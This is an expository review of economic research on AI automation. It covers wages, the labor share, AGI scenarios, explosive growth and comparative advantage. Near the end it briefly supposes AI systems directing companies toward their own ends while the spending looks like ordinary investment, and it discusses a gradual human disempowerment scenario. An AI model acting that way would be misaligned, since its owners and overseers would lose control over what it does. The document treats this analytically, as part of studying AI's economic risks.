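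Dependence between tasks can also work against people. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study work as a sequence of steps and find that AI tends to perform steps in unbroken chains. AI is more likely to do a step if it already does an adjacent one. A person might be the better choice for a step in the middle of a chain, considered alone, and still lose it because the benefit doesn't justify handing the work to them and back to AI.

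Machines may be able to do most tasks before they can do most jobs in full. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats a job as a bundle of core tasks and asks when machines can do all of them. If machines can do a fraction β of all tasks, and a job's τ core tasks are a random draw from them, the probability that machines can do the whole job is β^τ. When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, they can fully do only 35 percent of ten-task jobs. At 99 percent of tasks, they can fully do 90 percent of those jobs. Total labor income can then collapse because few jobs are left, while average pay in those jobs holds up. Wage statistics that cover only people in work would give little warning. If the tasks that AI can do cluster together, as Demirer and colleagues find for steps, whole jobs would be automated earlier than the formula implies.

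### Estimates of the productivity effect

How much AI raises output determines whether the productivity effect can make up for displacement. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labor and capital) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on them, much as a saving of a third on a tenth of costs produced the 4 percent in the ten-task economy. He estimated that about 20 percent of tasks were exposed to AI, that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within a decade, and that each automated task would become about 14 percent cheaper.

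Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*. They kept Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence for its inputs differently, and estimated a gain of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. At their median, AI adds about as much in one year as it does in ten under Acemoglu's estimate. In late 2025, Anthropic estimated from conversations with its Claude models that the AI of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade, if its use became widespread. That figure measures output per hour, which also rises when workers get more capital, and Anthropic sells the technology it was assessing.

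Acemoglu's estimate is now out of date. The 23 percent figure came from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings came from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. His formula is still useful, but it gives a small estimate whenever AI can do few tasks or saves little on each. A small estimate would not be good news for workers either, since it corresponds to the so-so technology that cuts wages in the second row of the table.

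### Owners and consumers

Task-based models determine how much capital earns but not who receives those earnings. Nakamura and Zeira assume a small country that can borrow without limit at a constant world interest rate, which is one way to keep the price of capital constant. If foreigners financed all the new machines in the ten-task economy, 25 of the 30 extra units of output would go abroad. Workers would still earn 8 percent more, but foreigners would own much of the country's production.

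In Autor and Kausik's best case, workers use their higher wages to buy shares and so receive part of capital's growing income. Autor and Kausik also see dangers for democracy if workers own little, even while wages rise, and like Drago and Laine, they compare this case to mineral-rich states. Their theorem does not determine which case occurs.

The models are even less informative about whose wants the economy serves. The ten-task economy has only one product, so it makes no difference whether workers, shareholders or automated companies buy it. Caselli and Manning allow many products but assume that one price index fits all consumers, mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. Under that assumption, a rise in the price of land and electricity hurts everyone in proportion to their spending. The family in the earlier example spent a third of its income on housing, food and power before its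 income doubled and the cost of those goods rose sevenfold. An index for the whole economy could give those goods a much smaller weight and show a rise in the family's real wage.

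## Wages when AI can do every task

In most of the models so far, people keep at least some tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, means technology that can do every economically valuable task given enough computing power. Two papers on AGI seem to disagree about wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages collapse. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. In both papers, the labor share falls to zero.

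### Tasks ranked by complexity

Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the amount of computation a machine needs for each. Walking over rough ground is easy for people but takes a machine far more computation than adding up a spreadsheet. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises as computers improve. A unit of capital and a unit of labor are equally productive in the tasks machines can do, and only people can do the rest.

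New jobs offer little protection in this model because they combine existing tasks, and machines that can do all of those tasks can do the new jobs too. For example, writing prompts for an AI system is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing it, reading the result and judging it, which people did long before AI.

The outcome depends heavily on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, perhaps because the brain's computing capacity is finite, the automation frontier eventually passes that maximum and machines can do every task. If complexity is unbounded, some tasks always remain for people, though they may make up a shrinking share of the total.

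The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any of them holds back output. While machines are plentiful relative to the tasks they can do, labor is scarce and wages are higher than the cost of renting a machine. This ends when the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. Too few human-only tasks then remain to employ everyone at the higher wage, so some people return to tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage equals the cost of renting a machine.

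Suppose an economy has nine units of capital and one of labor, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. If the unit of labor would produce 1 without machines, the model gives these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
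| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Wages peak when about two-thirds of tasks are automated, after which the displacement effect outweighs the productivity effect. They then collapse, mostly as automation rises from 80 to 90 percent of tasks. Automating the last tenth has no further effect. Workers end up earning exactly what they would earn in an economy with no machines. More capital would then raise output but not wages, because a worker would still add only as much as one more machine.

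### Four scenarios

To simulate the transition, Korinek and Suh start with machines doing 60.8 percent of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor, which gives a labor share of 66 percent. They set the level of technology, A, to 0.5, so a unit of labor or capital produces 0.5 on its own. The elasticity of substitution is again 0.5, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year. The scenarios differ in how complex tasks can be and how fast the frontier moves.

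| Scenario | Task complexity | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Unbounded | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Grow with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Mostly simple tasks, with an unbounded tail | Fast, then slow | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

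The figures of 20 and 5 years are the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes these outcomes as a race between automation, which lowers wages, and capital accumulation, which raises them. In the bout-of-automation scenario, capital accumulation catches up because some tasks still require humans. Once machines can do every task, no amount of saving can restore the wage premium.

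Even if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, good wages are not guaranteed, because wages also depend on how fast tasks are automated. With the paper's parameters, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If machines take over less than 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow at twice the rate of automation and labor keeps a constant share of income. If they take over more than 18 percent, wages collapse even though some tasks always need people.

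Between those rates, wages rise forever while the labor share disappears. If machines take over 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year, for example, wages grow by 12 percent and output by 18 percent. (The paper's proposition gives a labor share of one for this range, but its own growth rates imply zero.)

All of this holds general technology, A, constant. If AI also speeds up research, A rises, and so does the wage that people earn after a collapse.

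### Reserving jobs for people

A society could reserve some jobs for humans even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, reserving jobs has the same effect as slowing the advance of automation. Wages in the model would grow fastest, at 18 percent a year, if a government limited automation to 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

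In the baseline AGI scenario, this government leaves automation alone for 14 years and then slows it, so wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first but eventually forgoes almost all the output it could have produced. The model has a single representative household that owns all the capital, so the policy raises that household's wages but makes it poorer overall. In a real economy, the policy would appeal mainly to people who own little capital or who value the influence that comes with being needed.

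Korinek and Suh also doubt that such limits would last. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving cases to people who make more mistakes.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo assumes that the economy develops AGI, meaning that a finite amount of computing power, or compute, is enough to do any kind of work. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts the necessary energy as part of compute. Under these assumptions, firms may still leave some work to people. For example, an AI system might match the best human therapist but use so much compute that a person would be cheaper.

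Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output cannot grow forever unless the amount of bottleneck work also grows or its value rises without limit. Energy production, logistics and science are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount and bounded in value while output keeps growing. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

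Firms eventually use compute for all bottleneck work. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, the amount of it would stay fixed while the rest of the economy kept growing, so an extra hour of it would become increasingly valuable. At some point, that hour would be worth more than the compute needed to do the same work. Supplementary work can stay human because its value may never rise that high.

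Once compute can do all bottleneck work, it and labor add together instead of multiplying. Suppose a house needs one unit of design and one unit of construction, which a designer and a builder can each supply in a year. AI needs 1 unit of compute for the design and 4 for the construction, so a house costs 5 units of compute. Each designer therefore saves 1 unit and each builder saves 4. With 100 designers, 100 builders and Q units of compute, the economy produces

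houses = (Q + 100 × 1 + 100 × 4)/5

Before AGI, another designer was useless without another builder. Now compute can do whatever work is missing, and each person adds a fixed amount to output. When all work is bottleneck work, the general form is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where A is the output from one unit of compute and H is the total compute that people's work saves. Supplementary work that stays human adds a separate term, which does not grow with compute.

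### The compute-equivalent wage

In a competitive market, workers earn what they add to output. For bottleneck work, this gives

wage = A × the compute needed to replace the worker

Comparative advantage still directs people to the work in which they save the most compute. The designer in the example earns a fifth of a house and the builder earns four-fifths. People in supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than the compute-equivalent of their skill, because firms would otherwise find the work worth automating.

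Total wages therefore cannot exceed A × H, and dividing by output gives an upper bound on the labor share:

labor share ≤ H/(Q + H)

In the housing economy, total wages stay worth 100 houses no matter how much compute there is. As compute grows from 1,000 to 100,000 units, output rises from 300 to 20,100 houses and labor's share falls from 33 percent to 0.5 percent.

For a rough sense of scale, suppose that replacing a person takes 10^16 operations a second, the low end of a range that Restrepo cites for the human brain. Eight billion people are then equivalent to 8 × 10^25 operations a second. If computers can perform 10^27, the labor share is at most

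(8 × 10^25)/(10^27 + 8 × 10^25) ≈ 7%

At the high end of the range, 10^18 operations a second for each person, the upper bound on the labor share is 89 percent. The bound also places almost no limit on the labor share today, since Restrepo puts existing computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, a millionth of the total in the example. But he cites a possible long-run capacity of 10^54, which would make the labor share negligible on either estimate of the brain's computing power.

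The brain's capacity is only a stand-in for the compute that an AI system would need to do the same work. If better software cut that requirement a hundredfold for every task, each person's work would save a hundredth as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce a hundred times as much, so wages would stay the same. But the bound on the labor share would fall from 7 percent to 0.08 percent.

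### Reconciling the collapse with the gain

Restrepo proves his result about total wages by imagining a zone without AGI. A small, representative group of workers moves there and produces things the way people did before AGI. If the group could earn more in the zone than in the AGI economy, moving it there would raise total output. But competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise output. Average wages in the AGI economy must therefore be at least as high as before.

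The pre-AGI economy in this proof has no compute, which is the only kind of machinery in the model. After the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, people likewise earn what they would earn in an economy without machines, so the lower limit on wages is the same in both papers. But Korinek and Suh's simulations start from an economy like today's, in which machines already do most tasks and a unit of labor earns about 1.40. After the collapse it earns 0.5, which is 64 percent less than at the start but no less than in an economy that never had machines.

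Workers could not avoid that loss by recreating today's economy in a zone of their own. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, each unit of labor in the zone would need 4.6 units of capital to produce 2.14 units of output. But once capital can do every task, its rental price rises from about 0.16 to 0.5, so renting that capital would cost 2.30, more than the output is worth. Caselli and Manning's more reassuring result rules out such a sharp rise in the return on capital.

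Scarce natural resources can push wages lower still. Restrepo says that his proof fails if production also needs other finite inputs, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. One version of Korinek and Suh's model includes an input of this kind, such as minerals, whose owners receive a tenth of output. Suppose this economy produces 100 without machines, of which workers get 90 and mineral owners 10. If all tasks are automated and there are nine units of capital per unit of labor, workers get 71 and mineral owners 79.

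Wages and mineral income together rise from 100 to 151. Restrepo expects a combined gain of this kind and writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." Society as a whole does own them, but a worker with no land or minerals would be worse off. Restrepo also expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit that worker's loss. If the supply doesn't expand, the model supports the mechanism behind absolute disempowerment, in which machines bid up the price of things that people need.

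### Compute-limited and algorithm-limited transitions

The path wages take to their compute-equivalent level depends on whether hardware or software limits automation. In what Restrepo calls a compute-binding transition, AI systems can do the work, but there is not enough compute to run them everywhere. Within each skill, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and workers gradually move to the others. Their wages dip as they leave a newly automated task and can then recover. Total wages rise throughout.

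In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as the software works. Wages can jump up or down. Once software can do every task that a group of workers can do, their wage always drops, because they lose the premium they earned for being scarce.

Suppose the housing economy has 120 designers and 80 builders. Before AGI, it can produce only 80 houses, and because builders are scarce, competition gives them the full value of those houses. After AGI, builders earn the equivalent of 64 houses in total and designers earn the equivalent of 24. Workers' combined income rises 10 percent, but builders lose a fifth of theirs.

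Restrepo expects the actual transition could combine both kinds. His results for the two pure cases assume that all work is bottleneck work and that more compute in one part of the economy raises the value of labor in the others. Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios are closer to the algorithm-limited case because the automation frontier advances at a preset pace. If workers differ in the most complex task they can do, Korinek and Suh's model can also produce a shrinking group of workers whose wages keep rising, while everyone else earns the same as a machine.

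The compute-limited case would be easier on workers, although labor's share of income would still go to zero.

### When robots can make robots

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, show that the labor share can go to zero even without any technical progress. Their argument starts from the fact that a household can own any number of machines, but each member has only their own labor to sell. As households save, machines become cheaper relative to workers, so firms automate tasks that machines could already do but that were not worth automating before.

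The result depends on whether robots can make more robots without human help. In one of the paper's examples, when other machinery is nearly free, producing one unit of robot services takes half a unit of work. If a robot does 60 percent as much work as a person, making one robot takes the services of 0.83 robots, so robots can multiply on their own. If it does only 40 percent as much, making one takes the services of 1.25 robots, so production still needs people and robots become more expensive as wages rise. In this example, labor keeps half of national income if a robot does at most 50 percent as much work as a person. Above 50 percent, labor's share goes to zero as the economy grows.

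The general result also requires that automation be technically possible in every task and that some households be patient enough to keep saving. There must be limits on how far people can raise their skill in any one occupation, and as people get richer, their spending must not keep shifting toward things that humans make.

Under these conditions, labor's share of income goes to zero even if machinery is a poor substitute for work in most industries, because robots can do that work and keep it from becoming scarce.

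Wages can still rise without limit if people can always move, at a limited cost, into occupations where they have a larger and larger advantage over robots. This can also happen within a single occupation if a small amount of human work becomes ever more valuable. If there is a limit to how much better than robots people can be, wages have a limit too.

Ray and Mookherjee also let inventors choose whether to improve machinery, robots or human productivity, with equal chances of success. As spending on machinery grows, improving it is at least as profitable as improving human productivity, so the labor share still goes to zero. The labor share was stable in Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier model because that model gave people an initial advantage in new tasks, which Ray and Mookherjee do not assume.

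### High wages as an incentive to automate

In Korinek and Suh's model, the automation frontier advances at the same speed whatever workers earn. In a real economy, high wages give firms a reason to automate. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, credits the economist Phil Trammell with applying this point to the case where task complexity is unbounded. If some tasks are so complex that the people who do them keep earning high wages, those wages create an incentive to automate the tasks. The labor share could then fall even though harder tasks always remain.

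With Korinek and Suh's parameters, automating 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year would make wages grow by 10 percent a year and keep labor's share of income stable. But as wages rose, firms would gain more by replacing workers. If that raised the automation rate to 12 percent, wages would still grow, but labor's share would fall toward zero.

The incentive to automate weakens as wages approach the cost of the machines, so the argument supports a falling labor share more strongly than falling wages. A large reward for automating a task also does not guarantee that anyone can do it. If each remaining task is much harder to automate than the last, research spending could grow every year without making automation advance any faster. Ray and Mookherjee give a rigorous version of the argument, but in their main model machines can already do every task, and only the price of the machines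 keeps firms from using them.

### What the models establish for the disempowerment argument

Nottingham points out that the only chart in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues draws on the baseline AGI scenario, in which complexity is bounded and wages collapse. Labor's share can go to zero without bounded complexity or a collapse in wages. This happens in competitive models if machines can do all the work on which growth depends, the supply of machines or compute can keep growing relative to the number of people, and demand does not keep shifting toward human work. The third step of the disempowerment argument is therefore a standard economic result under these assumptions. The models assume the second step, that AI can replace human thinking in general, but do not test it.

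They give much less support to the fourth step, in which households lose their buying power. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the household that loses its wages also owns every machine, so it becomes far richer and keeps the control over investment that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

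## Explosive-growth models and the division of output

In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, several times the growth rate of today's rich economies. Replacing labor, which nobody can manufacture, with machines that factories can produce can be enough to cause such growth, even without brilliant inventions. But an economy growing this fast may put most of its output into building machines instead of supplying consumers, which looks much like the drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

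### Growth when machines do the work

Suppose an economy has 200 units of capital and produces 100 units of output a year. It invests 30 of those units, and 5 percent of the capital, or 10 units, wears out. The capital stock therefore grows by 20 units, or 10 percent.

If production is Cobb-Douglas, the number of workers is fixed, and capital earns 40 percent of income, 10 percent more capital raises output by only about 4 percent. Each new machine has fewer workers to go with it, so it adds less than the one before, while more capital wears out each year. Growth stops when output reaches about 208. By then the economy has 1,248 units of capital, and all of its investment, 62 units a year, goes to replacing what wears out.

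If machines can do all the work, new capital brings its own labor. Ten percent more capital then raises output by 10 percent, and the same happens the next year. Output is proportional to capital:

Y = AK

Here A is the output of one unit of capital, or 0.5 in the example. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, then

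growth = sA − δ = 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 10 percent

This growth continues forever, even if nobody invents anything.

Real production also needs land and minerals, which are much harder to increase. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at less than 5 percent. In their Cobb-Douglas version with a fixed resource, accumulating machines can no longer sustain growth by itself, and long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by one minus capital's share. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.5 percent a year when capital's share is a third and by 20 percent when it is 95 percent. In the second case, resource owners receive the other 5 percent of income and the labor share goes to zero.

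If machines are a poor substitute for some resource, a shortage of it eventually stops growth, and the resource's owners collect nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek doubt this will happen soon. They note that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

### How growth accelerates

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a definite date.

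A Type I explosion occurs if machines do all the production and technology keeps improving them. The growth rate becomes g + sA − δ, where g is the rate at which A improves. If A starts at 0.5 and improves by 2 percent a year, an economy that invests 30 percent of its output grows by 12 percent a year at first. A doubles about every 35 years, so growth rises to 27 percent after 35 years and 57 percent after 70.

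A Type II explosion can occur if AI systems also do the research. Better technology raises output, which pays for more AI researchers, who improve technology further. Suppose each doubling of technology takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 25 years, the second takes 12.5 and the third about 6, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so something the model leaves out must slow growth before then.

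Whether this feedback speeds up or fades depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues which implies that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 26 percent. If people still produce the goods, 26 percent better technology might pay for 26 percent more AI researchers. Their work would improve technology by another 8 percent, and the next round would add less than 3 percent.

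Automating production strengthens the feedback because extra output also builds the machines that produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive a condition for growth to accelerate without limit when AI does the research:

returns to research + capital's exponent in production > 1

Bloom and colleagues estimate the returns to research at about 0.32. Capital's exponent is the percentage by which output rises when capital increases by 1 percent. Growth explodes if the two add up to more than 1. With capital's exponent at a third, roughly its value today, the sum is about 0.65 and growth does not explode. If machines do all the production and resources have a 5 percent share, capital's exponent is 0.95 and the sum is 1.27, so growth explodes.

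Growth can explode even if people keep some tasks, as long as the elasticity of substitution between tasks is at least one. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and output still becomes infinite in finite time if better ideas raise output strongly enough. (Trammell later found an error in the published proof and repaired it.) With an elasticity below one, the remaining human tasks hold back growth, so growth explodes in these models only if every task is automated.

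Research on AI may have much higher returns than research in general. Trammell and Korinek report estimated returns of about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for software, so automating research could make progress in these fields explosive even if people still did all the production. But the semiconductor estimate assumes that the industry gained nothing from advances elsewhere. Automated researchers may also need data that only real economic activity can supply, in which case running more of them would eventually add little.

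*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects across several research sectors. Progress in one sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors produces a singularity, or Type II explosion, within six years. Growth accelerates much more slowly in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where bottleneck tasks matter more.

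Growth can also fail to accelerate because inventions become less profitable. Firms pay for an invention because they expect to earn money from it until a better one replaces it. If inventions arrive ever faster, each earns profits for a shorter time, and firms may stop paying for them. Trammell and Korinek note that in some models this limits growth even when research needs no people.

### Estimates of how fast output could grow

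Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 percent. They show that an economy could reach this rate without any technical progress if AI workers were cheap enough. In their model, output rises by 0.7 percent for each 1 percent increase in workers, human or AI, and by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent increase in other capital. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

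cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the saving rate. They estimate that the hardware and electricity to match a human brain would cost about $15,000, in which case a saving rate of 20 percent is enough. But that figure depends on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain does ten times as much computation, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. If hardware prices then fell a hundredfold, a saving rate of 4 percent would do.

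Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a one-time jump in output. If machines become practically unlimited in 90 percent of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold as workers move into the remaining tenth. Annual growth would be 58 percent if the jump took ten years, but less than 10 percent if it took fifty. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

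In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham starts with 100 million AI systems that can each do a person's work and assumes that their number doubles every year. He expects output to soon double nearly every year as well, until land, energy or minerals run short. Slow adoption would not prevent this. If potential output rises 32-fold in five years, closing 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output is enough to double actual output. The argument is sound if AI systems can do every task and keep doubling in number, but those assumptions already contain most of its conclusion.

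*GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research institute Epoch AI, adds the cost of expanding quickly. Users set the assumptions themselves, so it produces scenarios instead of a single forecast. As AI automates more tasks, labor becomes something the economy can accumulate, and output gradually becomes proportional to capital. But building factories or data centers in a hurry costs more than building them slowly. If I is the capital added before wear and tear, its total cost is

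I + aI²/(2K)

where a is measured in years. With a equal to one, an economy with A of 0.5 and depreciation of 5 percent would have to invest 69 percent of its output to grow by 25 percent a year, instead of 60 percent.

These models mostly describe economies in which AI can do nearly everything. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the next few years. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth by 2030.

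### High investment and human control

Suppose output is 0.5 times capital, 5 percent of capital wears out each year and fast expansion costs nothing extra. Starting from an output of 100, different investment rates give these results:

| Share of output invested | Annual growth | Consumption at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 30% | 10% | 70 | 113 | 182 |
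| 60% | 25% | 40 | 122 | 373 |

In the bottom row, consumption is only 40 percent of output, and most of the economy is building machines. Yet after ten years, households consume about twice as much as in the economy that invests 30 percent of its output.

People might freely choose to save this much. With no risk and no taxes, capital in this economy earns 45 percent a year after depreciation. For an investor who can save at that rate, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that consumption should grow by

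(interest rate − discount rate)/η

The discount rate measures impatience, and η measures how much the investor dislikes having less now and more later. If the discount rate is 5 percent and η is 4, the investor wants consumption to grow by 10 percent a year, which requires investing 30 percent of output. If η is 1.6 at the same discount rate, the investor wants 25 percent growth and invests 60 percent. Two populations could therefore end up with very different economies only because one was more willing to wait.

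Like the automated company that reinvested all its earnings, an economy that mostly builds machines can thus belong entirely to people who chose to save. If the owners in the bottom row still controlled their machines, they could cut investment to 10 percent of output and consume the other 90 percent without reducing the capital stock. People who had lost control could not make this change, but investment and consumption might be the same in both cases until they tried.

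High investment can also result from income shifting to people who save more. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mostly on wages save less than people who live mostly on capital income. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of income and save a tenth of it, while capital owners receive 40 percent and save 60 percent of it. The economy then saves 30 percent of its income. If the labor share falls to zero and capital owners save at the same rate as before, the economy saves 60 percent. Growth rises from 10 to 25 percent once machines do all the work, but workers who own no capital have no income.

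The bottom row of the table could describe either this economy or one in which every household owns machines and saves 60 percent. A low consumption share therefore doesn't show that people have lost control, and fast growth in total consumption doesn't show that most people share in it.

Who owns the capital can also affect growth. Trammell and Korinek, drawing on other research, describe a case in which automation may reduce saving because most of the capital belongs to retirees who want to spend it.

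### Who receives the income in each model

The growth models differ in who decides how much to invest and who receives the income:

| Model | Who chooses investment | Who receives the income | AI systems as owners or consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | Nobody: it is a fixed share of output | Capital and labor, without named owners | None |
| Trammell and Korinek | Usually a fixed share; sometimes an investor planning consumption | Capital, labor and sometimes land, without named owners | None |
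| Erdil and Besiroglu | Nobody: the saving rate is fixed | Not divided among people | None in the equations, but they discuss AI consumption |
| *GATE* | A planner acting for one household | That one household | None |

Aghion and colleagues assume competitive markets, so their model determines how much capital and labor earn. When machines do everything, all income goes to capital. They also assume that investment is a fixed share of output, so growth doesn't depend on how many families own the machines. In Davidson and colleagues' paper, explosive growth depends on the strength of the feedback loops. Ownership would matter there only if it changed how much of the extra output went into research and investment.

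Trammell and Korinek say more about distribution. The labor share usually falls to zero, but they identify an exception. If machines can build more machines without people, but making consumer goods still combines people and machines in Cobb-Douglas form, growth can be rapid while labor keeps a constant share. For example, if capital's share in making consumer goods is 40 percent and the stock of machines grows by 25 percent a year, consumption grows by about 9 percent a year and workers keep earning 60 percent of what consumers spend. They treat this as a special case because it disappears if machines become slightly better substitutes for people in making consumer goods.

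Erdil and Besiroglu's model counts AI workers as part of labor, whose share of income stays at 70 percent. With 165 million people and ten times as many equally productive AI workers, people would earn only about 6 percent of total income. The rest of labor's share, about 64 percent of total income, would go to the owners of the AI systems, and national accounts would count it as capital income. Cunningham's calculation also treats AI systems as additional workers.

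In *GATE*, a benevolent planner chooses investment to maximize the value of one representative household's consumption over time. Users can assume either that workers displaced by AI all find other tasks or that they leave the labor force permanently. Even if they leave, the household receives all of the economy's consumption, so nobody in the model becomes poor by losing their job. The model also assumes that the planner builds machines only to raise the household's later consumption, so it cannot represent an economy that grows for its own sake.

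Epoch AI says it used a planner to avoid arbitrary choices about market structure, and suggests that the results may be a reasonable forecast if the main markets are competitive. This is a defensible way to estimate total output, but it can't be used to determine whether households would own the machines or be able to direct them, because the planner owns and directs the machines on their behalf.

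No model in the table includes AI systems that own property or decide what to buy for themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu come closest when they ask whether AI consumption should count as output. If AI workers counted as extra people, doubling the population could double output without raising anyone's standard of living. If their consumption does not count, explosive growth has to come from much higher consumption or investment per person, which may be harder to achieve without new kinds of goods. They think there is still plenty of room for such growth, because in most countries, raising everyone to the living standards of the richest residents would multiply GDP many times over.

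National accounts would not have a separate entry for AI consumption either. A company's spending on electricity for an AI system counts as a cost of production, and its spending on chips counts as investment. If AI systems began to direct companies toward their own ends, much of the companies' spending would therefore appear as investment, just as it would if the owners were saving for later.

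## Whether comparative advantage protects human wages

Several of the growth models treat AI systems as additional workers. Economists usually use comparative advantage to argue that people could still find paid work even if these systems outperformed them at everything. David Ricardo set out this principle in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making every product.

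A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it has the lower opportunity cost, meaning that it gives up less of other things by doing the task. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two producers whose opportunity costs differ can produce more in total if each does more of the task in which it has the advantage, and both can gain by trading at some price.

Suppose that in a day, an AI instance (one running copy of a system, with a robot for physical work) can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals, while a person can write 1 report or cook 10 meals. The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up one report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. They therefore produce more if the person cooks and the AI writes, which yields 10 meals and 100 reports. If the person wrote instead, and the AI cooked 10 meals and spent the rest of the day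 on reports, they would produce 10 meals and 91 reports.

The gain from trade is the nine extra reports, however cheap AI becomes, but the most a person can earn falls with the price of AI. Ten meals from a person save an employer a tenth of an AI-day, so no employer would pay more for them than that tenth costs. The person can earn up to $500 if an AI-day costs $5,000, but only up to ten cents if it costs $1.

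### The case for well-paid work

The economics writer Noah Smith made a widely discussed optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he reposted in 2026 with a new preface. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. But running AI takes compute, which is limited at any one time, and human work does not use it. In his example, the compute for a medical appointment worth $1,000 could instead do $2,000 of electrical engineering. It then makes sense to leave the appointment to a human doctor, even though her work is worth only $200.

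Technologists often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap compute will become. He replies that "AI's opportunity cost does not go to zero", because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society bids up the price of AI's best uses. He argues that a richer society would also pay people more, so that if GDP reached $10 million a person, the rich would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that less skilled workers' incomes rose over the past three centuries even as population growth, transport and communications exposed them to competition from many millions of people who were better at every task. A professor might be faster on an assembly line than the people who work there, but she cannot work there and teach at the same time. Tabarrok expects AGI to face similar limits, since "there would still not be an infinite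 or costless supply of intelligence".

The historical record is weaker evidence that comparative advantage protects wages than it appears. Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that wages rose mainly because technology and capital grew faster than the number of workers, not because of comparative advantage. Technology and capital may not keep outpacing the number of workers if the new workers are AI instances that a factory can produce by the million.

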